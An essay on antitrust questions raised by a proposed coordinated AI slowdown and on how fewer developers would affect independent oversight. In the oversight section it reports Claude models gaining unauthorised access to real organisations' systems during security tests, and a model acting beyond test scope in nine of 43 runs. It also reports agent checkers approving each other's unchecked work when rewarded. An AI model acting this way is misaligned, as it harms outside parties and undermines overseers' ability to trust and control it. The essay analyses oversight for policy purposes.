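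The Trump administration has gone further than Ferguson, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. A moat, in business slang, is whatever protects a company from competitors. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (2026), a Washington Monthly article, Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao call the request for an exemption "a ruse" and propose a structure for safety talks instead. Earlier in the year, before Amodei's essay, senators had tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill, Gold (2026) reports in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*.

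Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei means what he writes, but argues that every proposal in the first essay benefits Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to go public. He thinks Amodei wants the government to require everyone to run the tests that Anthropic already runs. Karpf also doubts that evaluators can stay independent without government backing. He argues that banks admit supervisors because the law requires it, and that evaluators who earn a fraction of what AI companies pay their engineers will eventually apply for jobs at those companies. People hoping to work for an incumbent would then decide whether newcomers' models were safe.

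Amodei's second essay weakens part of Karpf's criticism. As Mowshowitz quotes it, Amodei wants a federal law to set minimum requirements that states can generally exceed, and complying with it would not protect a company from lawsuits over harm caused by its carelessness. A company that wanted rules only to hamper its rivals would be unlikely to ask to remain subject to state laws and lawsuits. But a large company can afford more lawyers than a start-up, so even these burdens would be lighter for Anthropic than for a newcomer.

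Others object that the industry is being left to police itself. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, dismissed the Accord and called self-regulation by big technology companies "a proven failure", according to ABC News' *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police* (2026). Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk* reports that Europe's top competition official said competition in AI reduces risk, and also raised concerns about the need to regulate AI companies. If competition reduces risk, an agreement to compete less would need a stronger justification than the companies have given. A senior American official said at the same time that enforcers needed to hear more about the proposed cooperation before deciding whether it was a problem.

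Developers can answer that competition also creates the danger they describe, because each company has a reason to skip precautions that its rivals skip. The employees who signed the July statement made this argument, and not all of them would profit from a lock-out. Some of the most worried people, including Lifland, want a far longer slowdown than the companies do. The companies' motives are therefore a separate question from the merits of a slowdown, and a safety rule adopted in good faith can still keep out newcomers.

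### What the law says about agreements between rivals

The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts automatically condemn some agreements between competitors, such as those that fix prices or limit output with no other purpose. They judge most others under the rule of reason, which weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. Joint safety tests would normally fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to delay better models looks more like a limit on output, and a court might condemn it whatever the motive.

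Governments have previously acted against agreements to hold back technology. In 1969 the US Justice Department sued four American carmakers for allegedly agreeing not to compete in developing pollution controls, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to clean diesel exhaust better than the law required. The carmakers' agreements delayed cleaner cars, whereas AI developers would be delaying a product they consider dangerous. That is a better reason, but American courts may not be able to consider it.

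*National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978) is an obstacle to defending an agreed slowdown on safety grounds. The society had forbidden its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court held that an association cannot defend such a ban by claiming that competition itself is harmful. One of the experts the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, consulted in November thought the case arguably prevents enforcers from balancing lost competition against safety.

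Most of the experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance from the competition agencies would help. One suggested that a standard-setting body could deal with safety under existing law. Another recalled "a long history of industry collaborations setting anticompetitive standards under color of safety justifications". At least one thought that explicit coordination would need an exemption or guidance, because otherwise competition would gradually erode.

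The *Buist* plaintiffs first have to prove that there was an agreement, and American courts do not infer one merely because rivals act alike. Three executives' public praise for a fourth's proposal is weak evidence that their companies committed to anything, especially as Amodei had asked for the law to change first. The law generally protects companies that ask the government for regulation or an exemption, and the plaintiffs do not object to their doing so. They complain that subscribers would get worse models, so a slowdown that let newcomers catch up could harm these plaintiffs while helping entrants.

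### Joint refusals to deal

The law is stricter when rivals act together against an outsider. A company acting alone can usually choose its customers, as Anthropic did when it dropped Windsurf. If several competitors agree not to supply someone, American courts treat it as a joint refusal to deal, or group boycott. In *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), the Supreme Court held that such boycotts are automatically illegal mostly when the group has market power or exclusive control of something a rival needs to compete. The largest chip and cloud suppliers might well qualify if they acted together.

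*Radiant Burners* (1961) shows how a safety test can serve as a boycott. Radiant made gas burners and could not get the American Gas Association's seal of approval. It alleged that the tests were arbitrary, that its competitors influenced them, and that gas companies refused to supply gas for burners without the seal. The Supreme Court allowed the case to go ahead. An AI developer could make much the same complaint if it failed an audit designed by its rivals and no cloud company would then rent it chips.

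Competitors can also abuse the way standards are written. In the 1980s, makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited people to join a fire-safety association and vote against plastic pipes at its annual meeting. In *Allied Tube* (1988), the Supreme Court ruled that this was not protected lobbying, even though many governments routinely adopted the association's code as law. The standards meetings under the Accord could face similar scrutiny if the companies used them to set requirements that only they could meet.

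### What a narrow waiver would cover

Amodei asked for a waiver covering certain kinds of safety conversations, which the government would enable but not necessarily join. According to Law360, the companies asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would let them pursue a coordinated slowdown. The difference is large because the companies can already hold many safety conversations legally.

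| What rivals do together | Likely position under US law now | Effect on newcomers |
|---|---|---|
| Share warnings about dangerous model behaviour | Usually legal | Helpful if newcomers receive them too |
| Write common safety tests | Usually legal if the process is fair | Adds costs, mostly for small developers |
| Agree on waiting periods or release dates | Risky without a waiver | Helps those who are free to keep going |
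| Refuse to supply companies that stay outside | Often illegal | Could shut them out |

A narrow waiver would therefore mainly matter for waiting periods and release dates. Congress could allow a slowdown and still leave it illegal for developers to jointly refuse supplies to outsiders, the practice that would harm newcomers most. It could also keep prices and customers out of the talks, open the talks to any developer, and set a date for the waiver to expire.

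The form of the permission also affects how well newcomers are protected. Several of the Chamber's experts suggested a business review letter, in which the Justice Department tells companies whether it intends to challenge a plan. The department can quickly withdraw such a letter if the plan starts to exclude rivals. But the letter does not stop customers or excluded competitors from suing, so companies that had one could still face a case like *Buist*. Only Congress can remove that risk, and doing so would also take away a newcomer's right to sue unless Congress wrote an exception for joint refusals.

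## What would fewer developers mean for the oversight of AI?

Besides raising prices for customers, a lock-out would leave the people who check AI systems for dangerous behaviour with fewer companies to examine and compare. Pluralism in oversight means that several independent parties have the access, skill and standing to check AI developers and their systems. Four kinds of checker can contribute, and each depends on something different.

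| Checker | Example | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | The non-profit METR examines Anthropic's internal data | Developers that let it in |
| Regulators and public institutes | The UK AI Security Institute tests models' hacking skills | Experts whom developers also want to hire |
| Rival developers | OpenAI compared Claude's safety with that of its own models | Permission to use a competitor's model |
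| Models of different origin | One company's model marks another's answers | Models that make different mistakes |

### What overseers lose when the industry shrinks

An evaluator with no legal right of entry can work only with developers that admit it. If 30 developers admitted it, it could lose a thirtieth of its work by angering one of them. If there were only two, it could lose half, so it would have more reason to soften its criticism.

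Evaluators also need other developers for comparison. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's scores on an index combining many benchmarks had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. When METR included other developers' models, the figure was 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than others. METR would not have known about the difference between the two figures if it had only one developer to study.

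Rivals have a commercial motive to find faults in each other's models. If only two developers remained, each could retaliate by exposing the other's faults, so both might keep quiet about problems they shared, much as two petrol stations can keep prices high without an agreement.

Regulators depend on developers for expertise, because people mostly learn to build frontier models by working for the few companies that build them. Aviation regulators have also relied on the industry they oversee. The US regulator let Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the 737 MAX, whose faulty flight-control software then contributed to two fatal crashes, in 2018 and 2019.

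Companies that rely on the same supplier can share its mistakes. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems during security tests built by the same outside partner. The partner told Claude that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it. If that partner had built tests for every developer, they could all have had the same problem.

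Outside checks helped uncover the fourth case, which Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts had missed. Staff came across the missing transcripts in August while gathering material to share with METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious.

Public institutes find problems too. In tests by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took actions outside the test's intended scope in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately left internet access on, as it normally did at the time, which made the incident possible. More overseers can therefore also mean more chances for mistakes in oversight.

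### Do models make the same mistakes?

People cannot read 481 million transcripts, so Anthropic had Claude review the 9.2 million that a first scan had flagged. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) also includes Claude's review of its misalignment assessment. A model from another company would seem a more independent reviewer, but only if it made different mistakes from Claude.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong answers, so two models that both answered wrongly would pick the same wrong answer a third of the time by chance. They did so 60 per cent of the time. In a second test, with 349 models and more possible answers per question, the figure was 42 per cent, compared with 13 per cent by chance.

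Suppose a second model checks the first by answering the same questions and raising an alarm whenever the answers differ. Each model is right 80 per cent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, the checker would miss about 7 per cent of the first model's errors (0.2 × 1/3) because it would give the same wrong answer. At the 60 per cent rate of agreement when both models are wrong, it would miss 12 per cent (0.2 × 0.6). Questions that are hard for one model are often hard for the other, and if the checker failed half of the questions the first model failed, it would miss 30 per cent (0.5 × 0.6).

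In the first test, using a different company's model helped little, as two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers only 2 percentage points more often than two from different companies. Two models that were both one standard deviation above average in accuracy agreed on wrong answers about 13 points more often than two average ones. In the second test, a shared company added 7 points, a shared basic design 8 and high accuracy only 5.

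The effect can add up across many checkers. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each interviewed the top quarter of the same applicants. If the employers had ranked them independently, only 0.3 per cent of applicants would have received no interview. When each employer ranked them with a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent received none.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how much more often two models agree than their accuracy alone would produce. If two unrelated models are each right 90 per cent of the time, they will both be right or both be wrong on 82 per cent of questions. If two models with that accuracy match on 91 per cent, halfway from 82 to 100, the basic measure is 0.5. The refined measure counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement and accounts for how confident each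 model was.

Nine models then marked other models' written answers without an answer key. All nine gave higher marks to models that were more similar to themselves. The correlation between similarity and marks averaged 0.84, and it was still between 0.35 and 0.65 after allowing for how accurate the marked models were. For example, Alibaba's largest Qwen2.5 model judged a much smaller Qwen2.5 model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model from Meta 67 per cent of the time, although the Llama model had scored 51 per cent on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the small Qwen model 41 per cent.

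Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models and found that the more capable ones made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. This is a correlation from multiple-choice tests of models that are now old, but Cahyono's newer experiment points the same way. In it, agents built on different models still approved each other's unchecked work while they were rewarded for it.

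An industry with 20 developers may contain far fewer than 20 independent checkers. Newcomers that save money by distilling a leading developer's model might add the least variety, because a model trained on another model's answers is likely to learn some of its mistakes.

### Why fewer developers might be safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the case for fewer developers with a model in which several teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a random level of skill and then chooses a level of care between 0 and 1. A team's speed is its skill minus its care, and the fastest team wins. If the winner chose a care level of 0.8, there is a 20 per cent chance of disaster.

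A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if there is a disaster, whoever causes it. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. At an enmity of 1, the team considers a rival's safe win as bad as a disaster.

Suppose skill varies between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.5, and no team knows anyone's skill, including its own. Each of *n* teams then has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team increases its care by a small amount *x*, its expected payoff rises by *x*/*n* because its AI is safer when it wins. But its chance of winning falls by *x*, and each lost win reduces its expected payoff by *s*/2, where *s* is the level of care that all the other teams take. The gain and the loss balance when 1/*n* = *s*/2, so each team chooses *s* = 2/*n*.

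If every team knows everyone's skill, the leading team takes only as much care as its lead allows. If it took more, the second team could cut its own care, overtake the leader and expect to be better off. The most care the leader can take is therefore its lead divided by the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. With more teams, the lead tends to be smaller.

| Number of teams | Chance of disaster if nobody knows any team's skill | Chance of disaster if everyone knows every team's skill |
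|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% |
| 10 | 80% | 82% |

These percentages depend on the chosen numbers. If skill varied between 0 and 2 instead, the risk with five teams in the first column would fall from 60 to 20 per cent, because cutting care would be less likely to change who won.

The model depends on several strong assumptions. It assumes that one team wins everything and the race then ends, whereas today's developers seldom stay among the best for long. It also assumes that being careful always slows a team down, although an unreliable product can also lose customers. Finally, it assumes that only the winner can cause a disaster. If several developers could each cause one, having more of them would be more dangerous than the model suggests.

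Most importantly for oversight, nobody in the model can stop a careless team. If an inspector could make every team choose a care level of at least 0.9, the risk would be at most 10 per cent whether there were two teams or ten. The model therefore supports having fewer developers mainly where oversight is weak.

Competition might also make developers more careful about safety. Amodei writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and that those companies then become more interested in the practice. He has an obvious stake in this account, but if he is right, the effect depends on recruits having rival employers to turn down.

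Fewer developers would be cheaper to inspect. Bot Mutiny reports that METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks, or about 28 weeks of one person's work. Giving the same attention once a year to all 47 companies that develop language models would take nearly 30 full-time evaluators, while five companies would take three. Most of the 47 are not near the frontier, and even 30 evaluators would be a small staff for a government, though finding that many qualified people may be harder than paying them.

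### What METR saw and what the public saw

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed partly because of its own tests of the model, Claude Opus 4.6.

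Two more reviews followed in the autumn, on different terms.

| | October review | November assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Whether models might cause catastrophic harm by acting against their developer's intentions | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
| What METR could use | Anthropic's internal risk report | Internal data and about 15 staff interviews |
| Anthropic's rights over the text | To veto it or remove parts | To remove non-public information |
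| What Anthropic removed | Nothing | Most of the evidence METR found most informative |

In their October *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk was probably low. They thought so mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to pose a high risk, rather than because Anthropic's safeguards or training had made them safe. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They had also seen examples that Anthropic left out of the public version, which made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

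METR's November assessment, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), found that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. METR explains that it could freely publish its main conclusions about risk but not most of the evidence behind them, though it listed the kinds of evidence it had to leave out.

The public and private versions of Anthropic's own report also differed on this question. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than a factor of two. The private version gave a central estimate just below two but added that a higher figure was plausible, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In a companion review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low but thought they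 might have crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

Anthropic said it removed information that could help other AI developers go faster. The racing model offers some support for this, because teams in the model take less care when they know more about each other's skill. But removing such information can also hide evidence that would embarrass the company, and readers cannot tell which reason explains an omission. If Anthropic had no rivals, it could no longer use competition to justify secrecy, though it could still want to avoid embarrassment.

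### Embedded evaluators and bank examiners

Amodei's first essay on slowing AI compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun to admit such evaluators, starting with a team from METR. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in categories set beforehand, and Anthropic decides what belongs in those categories.

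Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with Hugging Face. Anthropic wants evaluators to be independent, which rules out owning shares in the company they evaluate.

Karpf objects that bank supervisors are effective because the government can impose severe fines. Without such penalties, he expects embedded evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The comparison is only partly fair, because Enron paid Andersen, whereas METR says it took no payment from Anthropic beyond free use of Anthropic's models. But METR still depends on access that Anthropic could end.

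Gyges (2026) makes that point in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and adds that METR has too few staff. He also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its employees have close social ties to people at AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. He argues that an accountant with such ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

Legal power is not enough to guarantee good oversight. American regulators had examiners inside the largest banks before the 2008 financial crisis. But legal power does let an examiner stay after delivering bad news. Suppose a developer would lose 10 units of business from a critical report and the equivalent of 4 units in reputation from throwing the evaluators out. It would do better to throw them out whenever it thought the chance of such a report was above 40 per cent. If the law added a fine of 10 units for refusing access, the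 loss from throwing them out would rise to 14, so the developer would always do better to let them stay.

The White House Accord is voluntary, but Amodei's proposed law would require developers to admit evaluators, which would address part of Karpf's objection. Anthropic has promised to propose, by 15 December, how governments could support evaluators' funding, access and independence.

### Many developers or many overseers?

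Aviation suggests that having several independent regulators can help even when there are few producers. Boeing and Airbus make most of the world's large passenger aircraft. After the second 737 MAX crash, China's regulator grounded the aircraft within a day, and the European Union's followed the next day. The US regulator, which had relied most on Boeing, grounded it a day later. Far fewer regulators have the power to stop an AI product.

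AI evaluation is concentrated too. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed how AI agents might misbehave inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Using one evaluator makes the companies easier to compare, which Hugging Face's policy chief, Irene Solaiman, has complained is difficult when methods are inconsistent. But if METR's method misses a kind of misbehaviour, it misses it at all four companies. Adding an evaluator with different methods would probably improve oversight more than adding another developer with a similar model.

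Some benefits of having many developers are hard to replace, however. A regulator's threat to take a model off the market has to be believable, and it is more believable when customers have alternatives. Suppose leaving a flawed model in use would cause an expected loss of 6. If customers had no good alternative, withdrawing it would cause them a loss of 10, so a regulator that weighed both losses would leave it in use. If they could switch to a rival's model, the loss from withdrawal might be only 2, and the regulator would act. In June 2026, when the US government's order led Anthropic to disable Fable 5 and its Mythos models, customers could still turn to OpenAI and Google. A government might hesitate to issue such an order to the only supplier.

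Solaiman noted that repeating an evaluator's test may require the model's weights, which open-weight developers publish. Goel and colleagues used open-weight models to study mistakes that models have in common. If a lock-out left only closed models, researchers could test them only on terms the developers set.
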